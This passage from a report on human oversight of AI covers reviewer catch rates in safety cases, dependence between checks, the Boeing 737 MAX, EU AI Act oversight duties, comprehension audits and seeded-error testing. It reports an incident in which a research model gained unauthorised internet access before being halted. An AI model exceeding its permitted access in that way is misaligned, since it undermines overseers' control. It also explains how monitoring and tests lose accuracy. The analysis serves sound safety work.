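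| Overseer | Preparation for monitoring | When an error usually becomes apparent | Competing demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Extensive training and regular tests | Often within seconds or minutes | Planning and radio calls, or very little |
| Driver using Level 2 automation | An ordinary licence, and perhaps a manual | Within seconds | Phones, passengers and boredom |
| Clinician | Years of medical training, often little of it on AI | Days to years later, if at all | More patients waiting |
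| Code reviewer | Varies widely | Minutes to years later | Their own programming |

If pilots caught more errors than code reviewers, the reason might be the captain's authority, but it might also be that pilots practise for failures in simulators and soon find out when something has gone badly wrong. A radiologist may never hear about a missed tumour that another hospital finds two years later, and without that feedback they cannot learn from the error, even if they feel fully responsible for their work.

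The systems also have different error rates. An overseer whose system makes one error in ten thousand cases has less practice at recognising errors, and less reason to expect one, than an overseer whose system makes one in ten. To compare the share of errors that overseers catch, researchers would need to know how many errors each system made, and records from ordinary work seldom include that number.

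Responsibility may also be a result of these differences. Lawmakers tend to give a person the final say where they believe that person can prevent a disaster, but Britain's Act removes the driver's responsibility once the government accepts that a self-driving vehicle can manage without them. Comparing users-in-charge with Level 2 drivers would therefore mix the effect of immunity with that of a more capable car. The people differ too, since those who enjoy careful monitoring may be more likely to become pilots.

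The experiment with recruiters avoids these problems by randomly varying the AI's accuracy, but all the recruiters had the same responsibility. The tennis study looks at one occupation before and after a change in accountability, but that change also gave officials a machine that could correct their mistakes.

A large software company could run a better study by randomly assigning some AI-written changes to one named reviewer, who is answerable for them, and others to a team. Meta's trial showed that a company can assign reviewers this way. To measure vigilance as well as speed, the company would have to plant harmless faults in the code, keep the reviewers' workload and tools the same in both groups, and record how they searched and how many faults they found.

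## What a safety case may assume about human oversight

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting faults in AI-written code and counting how many they find. It can then use that figure as evidence in a safety case. Without such a measurement, it has to assume a catch rate, and the conclusion can depend heavily on that assumption.

### The catch rate in the argument

In the simplest argument, harm follows whenever the AI errs and the overseer misses the error:

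harm rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the overseer catches 90% of the errors, harm follows in 0.1% of cases. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers supervising a coding agent caught only 39% of the silent defects. At that catch rate, harm follows in about 0.6% of cases, six times as often. To get back to 0.1% with such overseers, the developer would have to cut the AI's error rate from 1% to about 0.16%.

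The estimated harm is most sensitive to the assumed catch rate when that rate is high. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the harm because the overseer misses twice as many errors, while a fall from 39% to 29% raises it by only about a sixth. A company that claims near-perfect oversight therefore needs unusually precise evidence of the catch rate.

The formula also leaves out what an overseer needs to catch anything. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions and attention, and the intention to do the job well. Giving someone more responsibility mainly affects the last condition. It can't fix a broken stop button, and it may do little to keep someone attentive while monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

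### Why a measured rate can go out of date

Overseers may relax when the AI improves, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did with the more accurate system. But even if they work as hard as before, the share of its errors they catch can fall, because the errors that remain may be harder to find.

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks. The overseer catches 98% of the 90 errors that are easy to spot and 18% of the ten that are hard. The overall catch rate is 90%, and ten errors get through. A new version of the AI makes only ten easy errors and ten hard ones. The same overseer now catches 58% of them, so about eight get through, whereas a safety case that used the old 90% rate would predict two.

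Growing volume has a simpler effect, which is that reviewers can't check everything. Suppose a reviewer can properly check 40 changes a day and catches 90% of the faults in them. If 120 changes arrive with the same rate of faults, and the reviewer approves 80 of them unread, the catch rate falls to 30%. Because there are also three times as many faults, 21 times as many get through.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of this in about 2,100 public code repositories run by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Among changes with no detectable AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines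 fell to 46% of their early 2024 level on those changes, and to 36% of that level on changes with detectable AI use.

If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. The figures are therefore roughly consistent with reviewers doing the same amount of work across more code. They are also consistent with cleaner code that needs fewer comments, and Bodkin and colleagues call them only suggestive of reduced attention.

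A catch rate also depends on who is held responsible for the errors. In the earlier numerical example, moving half the loss from the overseer to the developer cut the catch rate from 50% to 25%. A hospital that measured its radiologists' catch rate while they were personally liable could not assume the same rate after promising to pay their damages. The experiments with real overseers are too few and too small to predict how much the rate would change.

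Overseers may also get worse at their job over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. An agent works through many steps faster than a person can follow and keeps asking for permission to continue, until the person approves without reading. People who no longer do the underlying work also lose the skill to judge it. If developers train systems on these approvals, they may reward output that is easy to skim.

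Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other researchers' findings, and the evidence on lost skill is mixed. After their clinics adopted AI, Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but airline pilots who rarely practised manual flying had mostly kept their manual control. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while they are under way. There is little sign of adaptation yet, as programmers with more experience of coding agents did not catch detectably more defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' small experiment.

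### Dependence between checks

An organisation that doubts its overseer catches enough errors may add a second overseer. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a standard way to estimate how much this helps, drawn from human reliability analysis, the study of how often people make mistakes in technical systems. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

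THERP's usual starting value for someone who checks routine work against written materials is a 10% chance of missing an error, which matches the catch rate of 90% assumed above. But an analyst may not simply multiply by another 10% for a second checker. Let p be the chance that the second checker misses an error when working independently. If the first checker has already missed it, THERP raises that chance according to how strongly the second check depends on the first:

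| Dependence | Chance that the second checker also misses | If p is 10% | Harm rate if the AI errs in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 0.010% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 0.015% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 0.023% |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 55% | 0.055% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.100% |

The formulas also limit what a second checker can contribute, however good that person is. Even if p is zero, the second checker still misses one in 20 of the errors that the first checker missed under low dependence, one in seven under moderate dependence and half under high dependence.

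Analysts choose the level by judgement, considering factors such as how close the two checks are in time and place, how closely the tasks are related and how similar the people are. The fractions are conventions, not measurements, so the table is better for testing an argument than for predicting harm.

The earlier experiments cover almost the whole range of dependence. Cymek's inspectors, who could not see each other's marks, showed almost no dependence. Skitka's two-person crews missed as many unannounced events as students flying alone, as they would if dependence were complete. Possible sources of dependence include social loafing and shared blind spots.

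### The Boeing 737 MAX

When US regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, they accepted a safety argument that relied on people responding correctly. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down by adjusting the stabiliser on the tail. MCAS could activate when only one of two sensors measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

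Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately and follow a memorised procedure, without needing exceptional skill or strength. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed these assumptions.

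Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it was confident in the pilots. That classification determined the safety requirements for the systems that supported MCAS, including how reliable the equipment had to be.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate a sensor fault that might cause this. On a real flight, that fault would also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator therefore gave pilots only one problem to recognise instead of the several they would face at once in the air.

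Three crews encountered the fault. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser, switched it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned. They completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand. On the aircraft's next flight, a different crew faced more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes. The crew countered these until the last few, and the crash killed all 189 people on board.

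The FAA then ordered a fuller description of the fault in the flight manual and stressed that pilots should leave the motor off. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. The data also suggest that the motor was on again when MCAS acted once more, about half a minute before the crash, which killed all 157 people on board.

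These pilots were responsible for their flights, and their own lives were at stake. They worked hard to control the aircraft, so a lack of vigilance is a poor explanation. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked knowledge, because the alerts did not tell them which procedure to put first. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had expected of pilots and how these crews reacted.

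The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, none of which would make pilots more accountable for the outcome. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a fault, and to change designs, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write those methods into its rules. It also asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action, and to require their installation.

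A company could repeat Boeing's mistake by testing reviewers in a quiet room with one planted fault at a time. The catch rate would be weak evidence of how well a reviewer would do with 30 changes waiting, several failed tests on the screen and an AI assistant offering three explanations for the failures.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training,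 authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The National Law Review lists medical devices and machinery among these products.

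Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the law gives only the developer an explicit duty concerning automation bias, even though the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload, training and the working environment all affect it. They argue that one can read Article 26 as giving that organisation a similar duty, although the article does not mention automation bias.

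They also question the focus on awareness. A developer might treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice, although Article 14 demands effective oversight. Some measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce bias without making anyone more aware of it. In the experiments described earlier, Skitka's students missed as many unannounced events after a warning about automation errors as without one, which gives some reason for the same concern.

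A breach would be hard to prove. Careful people can also make mistakes, so one wrong approval does not establish automation bias. A court would need a series of decisions or an expert's opinion of the working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. Sometimes people also disagree about the right answer. If an AI system selects 30% of female applicants and 40% of male ones, it fails a developer's rule that the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher. An overseer may still judge that selection fair, or judge another selection unfair even though it meets the rule.

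Article 14 of the AI Act does not set a minimum catch rate, so complying with it does not establish the catch rate a safety case needs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to impose such a costly requirement. As a cheaper alternative, they propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

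### Safety cases and audits at AI companies

AI developers have begun to apply safety cases to their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

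In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. A Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass one safety review before OpenAI moves it from research to staff use and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may halt training or withhold the model.

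OpenAI relies on several layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous actions, and monitoring it so that people can intervene. The chance that all the layers fail together also depends on whether their failures are linked. If four layers each failed one time in ten, independently, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. With high dependence between each layer and the next, as THERP defines it, they would fail together about one time in 60.

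An incident in September 2026 shows how slow a human response can be. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected within 15 minutes that a research model had gained limited internet access, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The system does not shorten the time a person needs to decide. For unauthorised internet access, however, OpenAI now stops the job automatically when the monitor detects it, so the safety argument depends less on a quick human decision.

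Bodkin and colleagues are more concerned with whether the people who approve AI-written research understand it. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the team responsible for it at short notice. The audit resembles the oral examination of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their choices, without an AI system answering for them. They don't have to explain aspects of the model's inner workings that nobody in the field understands.

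If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. The consequences fall on the organisation, and Bodkin and colleagues would bar it from disciplining individuals, partly to avoid creating a moral crumple zone.

The number of audits depends on how common failure is. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is:

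1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%.

People could cram for an audit. Bodkin and colleagues would discourage this by giving short notice, protecting staff from punishment and requiring auditors to look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. They also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, but the 1996 finding they cite is about people who saw themselves as accountable, and an audit may not make staff feel accountable.

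No company has yet tried these audits. Even a well-run audit would measure how well a team understands its code, not its catch rate. A team can understand its code thoroughly and still overlook a wrong constant, although a team that cannot explain the code is unlikely to find subtle faults in it.

### Evidence for a claim of oversight

The most direct evidence for a catch rate comes from seeded errors, which an organisation plants in the AI's output and removes before they can do harm. Because the organisation knows where the errors are, it can calculate the share that overseers find. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses them should get a break, a different task or retraining.

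Measuring reviewers' catch rate precisely takes many seeded errors. If reviewers find 45 of 50, the measured catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If the AI makes errors in 1% of cases, missed errors could then lead to harm in 0.04% to 0.21% of cases. If reviewers find 450 of 500, the interval narrows to between 87% and 92%. The seeded errors also have to resemble those the AI really makes, including the hard ones, or the measured catch rate will be for a different task.

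Records of review time are easier to collect, but they are mainly useful for detecting poor checking. A reviewer who approved 500 lines in four seconds did not read them. But the students who double-checked a robot's inspections took as long as those working alone and still missed more defects, so spending enough time on a review doesn't show that the reviewer paid enough attention. Trends in review time may be more informative. Mitchell and colleagues would look for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work becomes more complex.

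A second reading can reveal real errors that the first overseer missed. Suppose another person rereads a sample without knowing the first person's findings. If the second reader finds 25 errors and the first had found 20 of those, the first reader's estimated catch rate is 80%. This method works without knowing the total number of errors, but it assumes that the two readers miss errors independently. In the earlier example, where each checker caught 95% of easy errors and 45% of hard ones, the true catch rate was 70%. The method would estimate 79%, because both readers tend to miss the same errors.

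It also takes many second readings to confirm that oversight works well. If only one case in 1,000 contains an uncaught error, someone would have to reread about 10,000 cases for the sample to contain ten. Seeded errors provide more information for less work, and second readings show whether the seeded errors resemble the real ones.

A catch rate applies only to the workload at which it was measured. If reviewers handled 40 changes a day during the test, the safety case should make a maximum of 40 a day a condition, and the organisation should let further changes wait instead of having the same people approve them faster. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks and shifts for long-running work, and suggest removing productivity targets that reward overseers for approving more.

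The organisation should retest when the AI's error rate changes, using seeded errors based on the new version's mistakes. It should also retest when responsibility changes, for example if an employer starts to indemnify its staff, a team replaces a named reviewer, or a contract moves liability to the developer. If the system, workload and types of seeded error stay the same, comparing the results before and after would show whether the change in responsibility made a difference.

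### Behaviour under test

Overseers who know that errors are being seeded to test them may search harder than they otherwise would, and the catch rate in the safety case would then be too high. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment caught more defects after seeing their first results, and one of them had started to suspect traps.

An organisation can reduce this problem by planting errors in ordinary work without announcing when. If overseers can't tell planted errors from real ones, extra effort to find the planted ones will also find real ones. The organisation can also plant errors permanently, so that overseers always work under test conditions. The measured catch rate then stays relevant only while the planting continues, so the safety case has to list the planting as one of the safeguards.

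Permanent seeding may even improve vigilance. If an AI errs once in 10,000 tasks and the organisation plants one error in every 200, overseers encounter about 50 times as many errors as they would otherwise, so they have less chance to get used to finding nothing. But they also spend time on errors the organisation created, and a planted error that nobody removes in time could do real harm.

Even an artificial test, using planted errors, can show that a safety case overestimates human oversight. If people who know they are being tested catch 60% of realistic errors, the safety case should not assume that they catch 90% during normal work. A high catch rate is harder to interpret, because the planted errors may have been too easy. The organisation can compare the result with real errors found later, but some of these may take years to appear and others never will.

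Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data to judge performance, and that any measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. If missing a planted error costs a reviewer a bonus, the test has changed what the reviewer is accountable for. The reviewer may check more carefully, or may reject anything that looks unusual, so the organisation also has to measure how much good work its reviewers reject.
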